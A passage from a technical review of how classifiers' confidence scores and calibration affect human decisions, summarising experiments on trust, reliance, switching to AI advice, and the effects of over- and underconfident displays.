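$$P(\text{yes} \mid h, b) \le P(\text{yes} \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

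Some rational rule is optimal if this holds, and nearly optimal if it fails by at most $\alpha$. With costs of 1 and 9, the paper's bound on the remaining loss is $10.5\alpha$ per case.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the model separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The person has to record a confidence first, and the system then shows a value calibrated for cases at that level. In the 35 cases, it would show 0 when exactly one of the original confidences was 0.9, and 1 otherwise. This method requires outcome data for every level of the person's confidence.

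Their first evidence came from 15,063 recorded predictions on four tasks. Measured by AUC, people who saw the model's confidence did better than the model alone on only one task, recognising US cities, which was also the best aligned. On the task of dating paintings, the model alone scored 86.7% and people with its help scored 82.0%. The tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment.

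A later experiment, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), held the task fixed. Its 703 participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a partly visible pile. Three groups got advice from the same calibrated model, but the visible cards were biased differently for each group to change the alignment. Players whose first guess was not the best one switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups.

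That difference is hard to attribute to the score, because the groups also saw different evidence. The theorem's limit on performance also barely differed between them. A fourth group provides a cleaner test, because it saw the same kind of cards as the worst-aligned group but got realigned confidence values. Its players chose the best colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this gain was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong.

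*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) examines how quickly someone could learn the best decision rule from experience. With four levels of human confidence and ten of model confidence, there are 40 combinations to learn separately. Under perfect alignment, it is enough to learn four thresholds, one for each level of the person's confidence. In simulations on data from the earlier studies, algorithms that assumed alignment learned faster than one that didn't on every task except predicting incomes from census data, where the assumption failed badly. The simulations tested algorithms rather than people, and gave them the outcome after every decision, whereas a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

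### What each use needs from the score

| Use | What the score must provide |
|---|---|
| Working through a list from the top, with fixed capacity | Ranking |
| Handing a fixed share of cases to a person | Ranking |
| One decision with stable costs and known past outcomes | Ranking and a tuned threshold |
| Automatic handover with a limit on errors | Ranking and a tuned threshold, checked again when the data change |
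| Costs that differ between users or cases | True probability over the whole range of thresholds |
| One list built from several models' scores | True probability from every model |
| Rare, severe errors | True probability near a very low threshold, or a cut-off tuned on many outcomes |
| Advice to a person with other information | True probability at each level of the person's own confidence |

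## Experiments on whether users follow confidence or accuracy

A classifier's confidence value can improve a person's decisions only if the person acts on it. A simpler option for users is to form an opinion of the model as a whole and follow its predictions often or rarely, whatever its confidence in a particular case. They can base that opinion on stated accuracy, which they learn from a developer or an experimenter, or on observed accuracy, which they see the model achieve on their own cases.

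### Measuring trust and reliance

Most experiments on this question use the same steps. A participant answers a question alone, sees the model's answer and then gives a final answer. Researchers use four main measures:

- Belief is how likely the participant thinks it is that the model's answer is right, averaged over the questions.
- Reported trust is a rating of the model as a whole, for instance from 1 to 10.
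- The agreement fraction is the share of all questions on which the final answer matches the model's.
- The switch fraction covers only the questions on which the participant first disagreed with the model. It is the share of these on which they changed to the model's answer.

Suppose a participant agrees with the model on 14 of 20 questions from the start and switches to the model's answer on two of the other six. The agreement fraction is 16/20, or 80%, and the switch fraction is 2/6, or 33%. Someone who ignored the model could still have an agreement fraction of 70%, but their switch fraction would be 0. The switch fraction is therefore the better measure of reliance.

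Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. People may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, so trust ratings are a poor guide to what they do. A high switch fraction isn't necessarily good. If a model is right 80% of the time, a person who always switches to its answer also adopts all its errors. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to record separately how often people accept a model's right answers and how often people reject its wrong ones.

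### Stated and observed accuracy without confidence

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with almost 3,800 people in total. Participants read profiles from real speed-dating events and, with a model's help, made 40 predictions about whether one person wanted to see the other again. After the first 20, they saw their own accuracy and the model's.

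In the first experiment, participants read that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or read nothing about it. The model's answers were the same in every group, and 80% of the first 20 were right. Before the feedback screen, people switched to the model's answer more often if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback, but only 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of 10 cents per right answer made no detectable difference.

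The second experiment varied the observed accuracy. When the model had got all of the first 20 answers right, people still switched more often with a stated accuracy of 90% than with 60%. When it had got only 55% right, stated accuracy had no detectable effect. The third experiment compared observed accuracies of 55%, 80% and 100%, and people followed the model more often when it had done better, whatever its stated accuracy. Stated accuracy still mattered after a poor performance in this experiment, perhaps because the two stated values were further apart (50% and 90%).

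Yin and colleagues also studied what people compare the model's accuracy with when they see the feedback. Their data fit the idea that people compare the model's observed accuracy with their own and rely on the model more if it did better, unless its observed accuracy was far below its stated accuracy.

### Confidence shown case by case

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 participants to judge whether the people in 40 census profiles earned more than $50,000 a year. The model's confidence was well calibrated and spread evenly from 50% to 100% across the cases. Half of the participants saw the confidence, worded as how many times out of 10 the model is right about similar people. After each case, all participants learned whether they and the model had been right.

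Participants who saw no confidence values switched to the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw the values switched clearly more often when the confidence was above 80%, but the two groups differed little between 50% and 80%. The pattern was the same when participants decided whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its answer. Both groups judged cases from the same range, so the difference comes from the displayed number, not from the confident cases being easier.

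However, final accuracy did not improve. The participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Cases where the model had low confidence were hard for people too, and people did worse than the model at every level of confidence, so rejecting its low-confidence answers did not help. Where the model had high confidence, people had rarely disagreed with it anyway. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence might help more if people and the model had different information. They tried to create this situation by withholding marital status, the most informative attribute, from one version of the model, but that version was almost as accurate as the full one and the results barely changed.

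### Confidence set against accuracy

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, varied confidence and both kinds of accuracy in the same experiment. They recruited 1,224 people online for the speed-dating task and randomly assigned each of them to one of eight groups, one for every combination of these values:

| Factor | Low value | High value |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of every answer | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
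| Stated accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Observed accuracy on the first 20 questions | 55% | 95% |

Participants saw the model's confidence next to each of its answers, along with a reminder of its stated accuracy. After giving their final answer, they also estimated the chance that the model was right. They got no feedback on individual questions, but after 20 questions a screen showed how many the model had got right and how many they had got right on their own. They then answered another 20 questions, with the observed accuracy added to the reminder. In this second half, all eight groups saw the same 20 answers from the model, 16 of which were right, so only the displayed confidence and accuracy figures differed between groups.

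Rechkemmer and Yin express the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread among people within the groups:

$$d = \frac{\text{average}_{\text{high}} - \text{average}_{\text{low}}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A value of 0 means the averages are equal. If the measure follows a bell curve in both groups, $d = 0.75$ means that a random member of the high group scores above a random member of the low group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

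The same difference in percentage points can give very different values of d. Before the feedback, among people whose model had an observed accuracy of 55%, high confidence raised belief by 7.2 points, which gave a d of 0.72. High stated accuracy raised the switch fraction by 5.5 points, but d was only 0.17. The implied standard deviations are 10 points for belief and about 32 points for switching, which varies more because some people almost always switch and others almost never do.

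After the feedback, the effects were as follows:

| Higher value of | Belief | Agreement | Switching | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence had the largest effect on what people said they believed but no detectable effect on what they did. Observed accuracy had a large effect on switching (d = 0.75). If the standard deviation of switching was still about 32 points, that is a difference of about 24 points in how often people gave up their own answer for the model's. Rechkemmer and Yin give a 95% interval of −0.08 to 0.15 for the effect of confidence on switching. On the same assumption, this allows an effect of up to about 5 points, but not one close to that of observed accuracy.

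Before the feedback, confidence may have had a small effect on switching. The effect was 0.15 in the groups with an observed accuracy of 55%, with an interval that just includes zero, and 0.06 in the groups with 95%. Stated accuracy increased switching by 0.17 and 0.30 respectively. After the feedback, a high stated accuracy led to more switching only if the model had also done well on the first 20 questions, much as Yin and colleagues found in 2019.

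Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's own estimate, and so trust confidence less. They also consider it potentially irrational to rely so heavily on a sample of 20 answers, but 20 answers are strong evidence when the values are this extreme. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 right less than once in 10,000 tries, so participants who saw this had good reason to doubt the stated accuracy.

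### What this experiment leaves open

Each participant saw either only low confidence values or only high ones. The experiment therefore tests whether people follow a generally confident model more often than a generally unsure one, not whether they follow the same model more often when its confidence is higher. Yet the main purpose of a confidence value is to separate sure answers from doubtful ones, and a participant who sees 0.83, 0.91 and 0.97 has no clearly doubtful answer for comparison.

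The three factors also varied by different amounts. The midpoints of the two confidence ranges are 25 points apart, the stated accuracies 30 and the observed accuracies 40. A smaller difference in observed accuracy would probably have had a smaller effect. These unequal differences can't account for the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.75, but they mean the two values don't measure how much people care about confidence and accuracy in general.

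Some participants had good reason to distrust the confidence they saw, because their model was badly overconfident, giving every answer a confidence of at least 0.8 but getting only 55% right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites the experiment as a sign that feedback can matter more than stated confidence even when that confidence is accurate. The design doesn't support the claim about accurate confidence, because confidence and observed accuracy contradicted each other in half of the groups. However, if people had ignored the confidence only where the feedback had discredited it, its effect on switching should have depended on observed accuracy, and Rechkemmer and Yin did not find that it did.

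The participants were lay people with little at stake. They received $1.50, plus $1 if one randomly chosen answer was right. They were also poor at the task, getting 54% of their own initial answers right in the first half and 63% in the second. Rechkemmer and Yin warn against applying the results to experts, to people trained in statistics or to decisions with serious consequences. The later sections on miscalibrated confidence and on professionals cover some of these cases.

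### Loans and job applications

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to approve or reject eight loan applications. Most participants saw a model's prediction, confidence and accuracy, with an explanation in some groups. They agreed with the model significantly more often when its confidence was high, and found those decisions less demanding. Yet when they rated what had mattered to them, they put the applicant's details first, the explanations second and the information about the model last.

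Stated accuracy doesn't always influence people either. Cau and Spano cite an earlier loan experiment by He and colleagues (2023) in which stated accuracy had no significant effect on agreement or switching.

In a second paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from 146 participants in the loan experiment and 96 people who had screened job applicants. Each person had seen both high and low confidence values. On the 1,066 decisions where the model was right, high confidence multiplied the odds that the person was also right by 2.83. In the regression's baseline condition, this raises the share of correct decisions from 49% to 73%. Confidence was the strongest predictor in the analysis, ahead of the type of explanation, which multiplied the odds by 1.46.

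Part of this effect may arise because a model tends to be confident about applications that are also clear to people. The regression doesn't account for what participants would have decided alone. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by including a group that saw no confidence values, and Rechkemmer and Yin avoided it by attaching different confidence values to the same answers.

Cau and Spano also calculated the loan model's confidence in an unusual way, from the entropy of its output on a scale of 0 to 100, and counted values below 44.3 as low. In a yes-or-no decision, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so a displayed value of 40 is not the chance that the prediction is right. Users could easily take it as advice to do the opposite, which would make the effect of confidence larger than with ordinary probabilities.

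### A trivia tournament

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with help from 16 AI agents. Other participants had built the agents from language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On some questions, an agent could answer for the team before anyone had checked its answer, unless the team had muted the agent. On others, the team agreed on its own answer, then saw two agents' answers, confidence values and explanations before giving a final answer.

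Recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether a team muted its agent. In one match, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their agents than they would have by leaving them on, although most muted them later than was ideal.

Confidence was not a strong predictor of whether teams switched to an agent's answer. Gor and colleagues also used video recordings to note the reasons teams gave. In revised answers where teams had a real choice, about 55% of decisions followed the two agents' agreement, about a third followed the players' own knowledge, and only about 2% followed confidence. When teams followed confidence, the final answer was right little more than half the time.

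The players had good reason to pay little attention to the agents' confidence. The values were not on a common scale, and when agents and players disagreed, choosing an answer by confidence was hardly better than guessing. The tournament also wasn't a controlled experiment, because confidence, explanation quality and question difficulty varied together. And the reasons people give for their decisions may not be the ones that influenced them, as the loan experiment showed.

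### When showing confidence improves the result

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, compared people who saw a classifier's confidence with people who saw only its top answer. Their 135 participants each sorted 192 distorted photographs into 16 classes and learned the right answer after every picture. Three classifiers gave the advice, and each participant worked with one of them:

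| Classifier | Change in odds of a right final answer | Change in odds of changing one's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as good as people | Not significant | +41% |
| Better than people | +14% | −30% |

Showing confidence helped only with the best classifier, and the effects on accuracy were small. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would gain about 3 percentage points with the best classifier and lose about 6 with the worst.

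When people saw the best classifier's confidence, they also changed their answers less often and their results improved. With the worst classifier, they changed their answers more often and did worse, so greater reliance didn't mean better decisions. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst classifier's confidence misled people because it was also the most poorly calibrated, but accuracy and calibration varied together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The display with confidence shaded every class the classifier rated as plausible, while the other marked only one, so participants may have responded to the extra options as well as to the confidence.

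Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that showing people a model's probabilities did not significantly improve their accuracy. In one experiment, people solved visual puzzles with a model that was right on 60% of them. Those who saw its probabilities for all the options got 60.5% right, and the groups that saw other kinds of support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. On questions from a law school admission test, people who saw probabilities got 47.0% right, and those who saw only the prediction got 48.5%. With 20 people per group, the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit.

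The probabilities for the visual puzzles did contain useful information. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a program had accepted the model's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and kept the person's answer otherwise. They made this calculation after the experiment, using the same participants' data, so it may be somewhat optimistic. The result suggests that participants didn't make full use of the probabilities. Participants had also rated the display with probabilities as clearer than the explanations.

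### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Confidence values one person saw | Information about accuracy | Effect of high confidence on following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 50% to 100% | Summary after practice, then the outcome of each case | More switching above 80% |
| Rechkemmer and Yin | Only low or only high | Stated accuracy, then a summary after 20 questions | None detected after feedback |
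| Cau and Spano, loans | Low and high | Stated accuracy | More agreement |
| Gor and colleagues | Values from several agents on different scales | Results of earlier questions | Weak |

Rechkemmer and Yin thought that confidence might matter more when it is the only indicator of performance that people see. That can't be the whole explanation, because confidence also affected behaviour in two experiments where people saw other indicators. Zhang and colleagues told participants how accurate the model had been in practice and gave them the outcome of every case, and the loan experiment displayed the model's accuracy.

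The range of confidence within a session fits the results better. Confidence had a clear effect where each person saw both doubtful and confident answers from one model. It had little or no effect where each person saw a narrow range, or where the values came from agents that could not be compared. A model's accuracy is a single figure for all its answers, so it can help people decide whether to use the model, such as whether to mute an agent, but it can't help them choose between its answers. Confidence can do that only if it varies. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because none of these experiments varied only the range within a session.

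The kind of feedback probably matters too. Users can learn how good the model is overall from a summary such as "19 of 20 right". If they see the outcome after each case, they can also notice whether high-confidence answers are right more often. Zhang and colleagues gave feedback after each case and found that people followed the confidence. *Learning to Trust* (2026) tests this learning separately by keeping the AI's accuracy at 50% in every group and changing only how confidence relates to correctness, so participants can beat chance only by learning what the confidence values mean.

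People's confidence in their own answer also affects what they should do. In a yes-or-no task the model's confidence is never below 0.5, so someone with no idea of the answer should follow it at 0.6 as well as at 0.95. Suppose a person's own answer has a chance $h$ of being right, the model's has a chance $p$, their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely at the start. If they disagree, the odds in favour of the model's answer are

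$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-h}{h}$$

and the person should switch when $p$ is greater than $h$. Participants who were right 54% to 63% of the time alone should therefore usually have followed both the less and the more confident models in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment. Equal switching in the two groups was not in itself a mistake. For someone who is 80% sure of their own answer, the difference between 0.6 and 0.95 should be decisive. People do respond to their own confidence. In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues with 27 participants, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

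The gap between belief and action in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment is harder to explain. They suggest that people switch to the model's answer only when their belief in it passes some threshold, so a rise that stays below the threshold has no effect. But confidence raised belief more than observed accuracy did (0.56 compared with 0.45), so if people acted on belief alone, it should have increased switching about as much as accuracy did. Their other explanation, anchoring, fits better. Participants stated their belief on a scale from 0 to 1 just after seeing the model's confidence on the same scale, so they may have moved their number towards it without changing their mind about the answer.

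Displayed confidence can also change how people feel about their own decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it was low. If a company tests a confidence display by asking users whether they find it convincing, users could therefore say yes even if the display doesn't affect which of the model's answers they accept.

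## Experiments on decisions made with miscalibrated confidence

To find out what a wrong confidence value does to people's decisions, researchers can keep a model's answers fixed and change only the numbers next to them. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, did this in two experiments with 126 people each. (The paper now has the title *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*.)

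Participants guessed whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw a model's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. The model was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its confidence averaged 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Individual confidence values stayed within 15 points of the group's average. Each person practised on 10 photographs, answered questions about the model, and then judged 30 more.

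### Ten points too high or too low

In the first experiment, nobody learned which answers were right. The gain in the table is the rise in accuracy from people's first answers to their final ones.

| Average confidence | Rate of adopting the advice | Gain in accuracy (points) | Participants who recognised the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 | 29% |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 | – |
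| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 | 26% |

A shift of ten points in either direction lowered participants' accuracy by about five points. The size of the loss is uncertain because, with 42 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference between 11.9 and 7.2 runs from about 1 to 8 points.

The loss makes sense given how good people were at the task. They got about 65% of these photographs right on their own, so someone who can't tell their better guesses from their worse ones should follow the model when its chance of being right is above 65%. In the group with matching confidence, the displayed values ran from 55% to 85%, on both sides of this threshold. The underconfident model's values ran from 45% to 75%, which made most of its advice seem worse than the participant's own guess. The overconfident model's values started at 65%, so people had almost no reason to reject its advice.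 Always following this model gives 70% accuracy, only 5 points better than people did alone. With matching confidence, participants reached about 77%, better than they or the model did alone.

Most participants thought the confidence was about right even when it wasn't. They chose between three descriptions (unconfident, well calibrated and overconfident), so random guessing would have identified the miscalibration a third of the time. They weren't shown the outcomes, so they could only compare the model's answers with their own. Seeing outcomes for the 10 practice photographs would not have helped much, because it takes about 84 outcomes to tell 80% from 70%, by the formula given earlier for checking a confidence value.

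### Telling users that the confidence is wrong

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told each group before the practice round whether its model was unconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and explained the term with an example. During practice, participants also learned whether each of their final answers was right, and afterwards they learned how many the model had got right. They again received no feedback on the 30 test photographs.

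| Average confidence | Recognised the miscalibration | Rate of adopting the advice | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 45% | 7.0 |
| 70% | – | 59% | 12.5 |
| 80% | 74% | 46% | 8.0 |

The gains were almost the same as in the first experiment. The warning made people using the overconfident model less likely to follow its wrong advice, but also less likely to follow its correct advice. People using the underconfident model should have followed its advice more often once they knew it was more accurate than its confidence scores indicated, but their adoption rate rose only from 40% to 45%, which could be chance.

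Trust in the model's predictions fell in both miscalibrated groups, although its accuracy had not changed. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge a machine as they would a colleague, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for a lack of skill.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. For the overconfident model, the example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The message also gave no instruction for using the numbers, such as subtracting ten points. The higher recognition rates are less impressive than they seem, because participants had just read the right answer to the recognition question. Li and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so the comparison between experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each.

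A developer who knows enough to issue such a warning can usually correct the confidence instead. In the groups where confidence matched accuracy, participants gained about 12 points with or without the extra information. Li and colleagues also consider better calibration the fundamental solution and recommend warnings for the many systems that are not yet well calibrated.

### High confidence in wrong answers

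*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants solved each puzzle alone, saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on 10 of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone solved about 26%.

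Fregosi and colleagues use "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" differently from the rest of the calibration literature. They call a piece of advice calibrated if it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it is wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 points (95% interval 18 to 23) with "calibrated" advice and by 2 points (0 to 4) with "miscalibrated" advice.

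By this definition, even a perfectly calibrated model would give miscalibrated advice whenever it was highly confident and wrong. The experiment varied discrimination at least as much as calibration. In the 8 "calibrated" cases, confidence separated right from wrong advice perfectly. In the 7 "miscalibrated" cases, confidence was high when the advice was wrong and low when it was right. The other 5 cases had medium confidence. Every participant saw both kinds mixed together, so in effect they had one adviser whose confidence was nearly useless overall for telling right advice from wrong.

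The results are still useful as a measure of how strongly people respond to a confidence label. Fregosi and colleagues report them as odds, which correspond roughly to these shares:

| Situation | Label | People whose final answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, advice wrong | Low confidence | About 1 in 8 |
| First answer right, advice wrong | High confidence | About 1 in 3 |
| First answer wrong, advice right | High confidence | A little over 1 in 3 |
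| First answer wrong, advice right | Low confidence | More than 4 in 5 |

So a low-confidence label made people ignore most of the advice that would have helped them. Part of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same advice. On the puzzles where correct advice was labelled low-confidence, it may have been harder to see that the advice was correct.

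People also rated the "calibrated" advice as slightly more useful, at 2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale. Fregosi and colleagues think participants may have sensed the mismatch in the other cases. Another possible explanation is that some had solved the puzzle and could see that the confident advice was wrong. The confidence label affected ratings more than calibration did, with averages of 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low.

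### Discrimination varied on its own

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) explicitly varied discrimination, which they call metacognitive sensitivity. Their 110 participants watched coloured dots for three seconds and named the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and confidence, could revise their own answer, and learned the correct one. Each participant did this 100 times with one of five AIs. Four of the AIs had the same accuracy but differed in discrimination, measured by AUC.

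Li and Steyvers also derive how well an ideal user could do. Suppose the user's own answers are always right with probability $h$ and the AI's accuracy is $\theta$. The AI's confidence, on the log-odds scale, follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones, with their centres $d$ standard deviations apart. The ideal user follows the AI whenever its chance of being right, given its confidence, is above $h$. The user's final accuracy is then

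$$h\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + \theta\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{logit} h - \operatorname{logit}\theta}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The first term covers the cases where the user keeps their own answer, and the second the cases where they follow right advice. The last column of the table applies this formula to a user who is right 55% of the time, the participants' average before advice.

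| AI accuracy | AUC of its confidence | Participants' final accuracy | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 77% |

Participants got most of the possible benefit. They could beat the ideal user in the last row because real people sometimes know when their own answer is good. People with the 55% AI did as well as people with the best of the 66% AIs and significantly better than people with the other three 66% AIs. An AI that is right less often can be the better adviser if users can tell from its confidence when to ignore it. This wouldn't hold for users with no ability of their own, who should always follow the more accurate AI.

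Recalibration can't produce gains like these, since it hardly changes the AUC. An AUC of 0.99 is far higher than most classifiers achieve on hard tasks. The increase from 0.76 to 0.89 is more realistic, and it produced a gain of 4 points.

### Correcting a real model

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, started with two neural networks that had ordinary calibration errors, one predicting rain in Australia and the other predicting whether borrowers would repay a loan. Isotonic regression lowered the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

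For the rain forecasts, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity. In each of 20 cases they saw a probability of rain, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel, and then learned whether it had rained. Another 175 people played loan officers and earned or lost up to 10 cents per case. Everyone also rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Different groups saw the raw probabilities, the calibrated ones, or versions with a further adjustment.

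Calibration changed neither the trust ratings nor the correlation between people's actions and the predictions. But this correlation is a weak test of calibration. If someone's willingness to cancel rose in exact proportion to the displayed chance of rain, the correlation would be 1 however wrong the forecasts were. Raw forecasts that were always ten percentage points too high would make this person cancel too often without lowering the correlation. The five-point scale is also coarse for detecting average errors of 6 to 9 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that people didn't follow the calibrated forecasts more closely, but it doesn't show whether they made better decisions with them.

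The further adjustment did raise the correlation. It comes from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people choose under risk. According to this theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the weight that people give to a stated probability $p$ is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\bigl(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

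Nizri and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.71$, a value from an earlier survey of Americans. A stated 90% then counts as only 79%, and a stated 10% as 17%. To offset this, a system has to exaggerate. For a true probability of 80% to carry its full weight, the display should read about 91%, and for a true 10% it should read about 5%. (The approximate inverse in the paper goes further at the upper end and turns 80% into 94%.)

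People's actions followed the rain forecasts most closely when the forecasts were calibrated and then adjusted in this way. The loan results were the same, except that the advantage over adjusted but uncalibrated probabilities was not significant. The adjustment also spreads the displayed values further apart, which can raise a correlation by making differences between cases more obvious. Nizri and colleagues included a group that saw the same displayed values with randomly chosen outcomes, and the correlation there was lower. The spread of the values is therefore not the only influence, but it could still explain why the adjusted forecasts did better than the merely calibrated ones.

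### Learning to correct a wrong scale

People who see outcomes can, in principle, learn to correct for a model's miscalibrated confidence. Li and Steyvers tested this with 200 participants in their later experiment, *Learning to Trust*. Each participant saw an AI's answer to a question about moving dots, along with its confidence in that answer, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately learned whether it was. The colours in the animation were equally common, so watching the dots didn't help participants judge the answer.

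The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different scale in each. The table gives the median confidence of its right and wrong answers and the share of participants' judgements that were correct:

| Scale | Right answers | Wrong answers | First 10 judgements | Last 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
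| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

The AI's overconfidence misled people at first. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten, when they did as well as the group with the standard scale.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula for the chance $v$ that a participant gives the AI of being right when it states a confidence of $c$:

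$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is general trust in the AI and $w$ is sensitivity to its confidence. After each outcome, both values change in proportion to the participant's error. At the start, people interpreted a stated 60% as about 70% and a stated 90% as 89%. After 50 rounds with the overconfident AI, they interpreted the same statements as about 32% and almost 99%. They had learned to trust the AI less in general and to pay more attention to differences in its confidence.

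The reversed scale was much harder. In this group, 44% of participants had an accuracy of 60% or less in the last 20 rounds, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. According to the fitted formula, these participants' sensitivity to the confidence fell to about zero, so they ended up ignoring it. The participants who succeeded reached a clearly negative sensitivity, meaning they had learned to read the scale backwards.

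The task was easier than most real ones. On every scale, the confidence values separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could be correct 97% of the time. A few outcomes are enough to reveal such a pattern. The participants also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's answer, and they never had to wait for an outcome.

### What a few confident errors do to trust

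A model may also be miscalibrated only some of the time. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game of 60 questions about invented facts, so that nobody could look up the answers. Participants saw an AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their judgement. They then learned whether they had won the bet.

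The AI behaved consistently for most of the game, but in one group it answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with confidence between 70% and 100%. After it went back to normal, participants still bet only about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group without these errors. They also judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% in the control group. Five right answers with very low confidence lowered bets by less. Later earnings were 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 after the underconfident answers and 4.0 after the confident errors.

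Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 (cents) | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Later earnings per question (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 92% | 92% | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 87% | 88% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 84% | 82% | 5.0 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 86% | 90% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 80% | 86% | 3.7 |
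| 9 | 5.6 | 72% | 84% | 2.9 |

A single error had no clear effect on the bets. After many errors, people's judgement mostly recovered by the end of the game, but their bets stayed low. This caution reduced their earnings, because a bet won as much when right as it lost when wrong. With those payoffs, anyone with more than an even chance of being right earns most on average by betting the full 10 cents.

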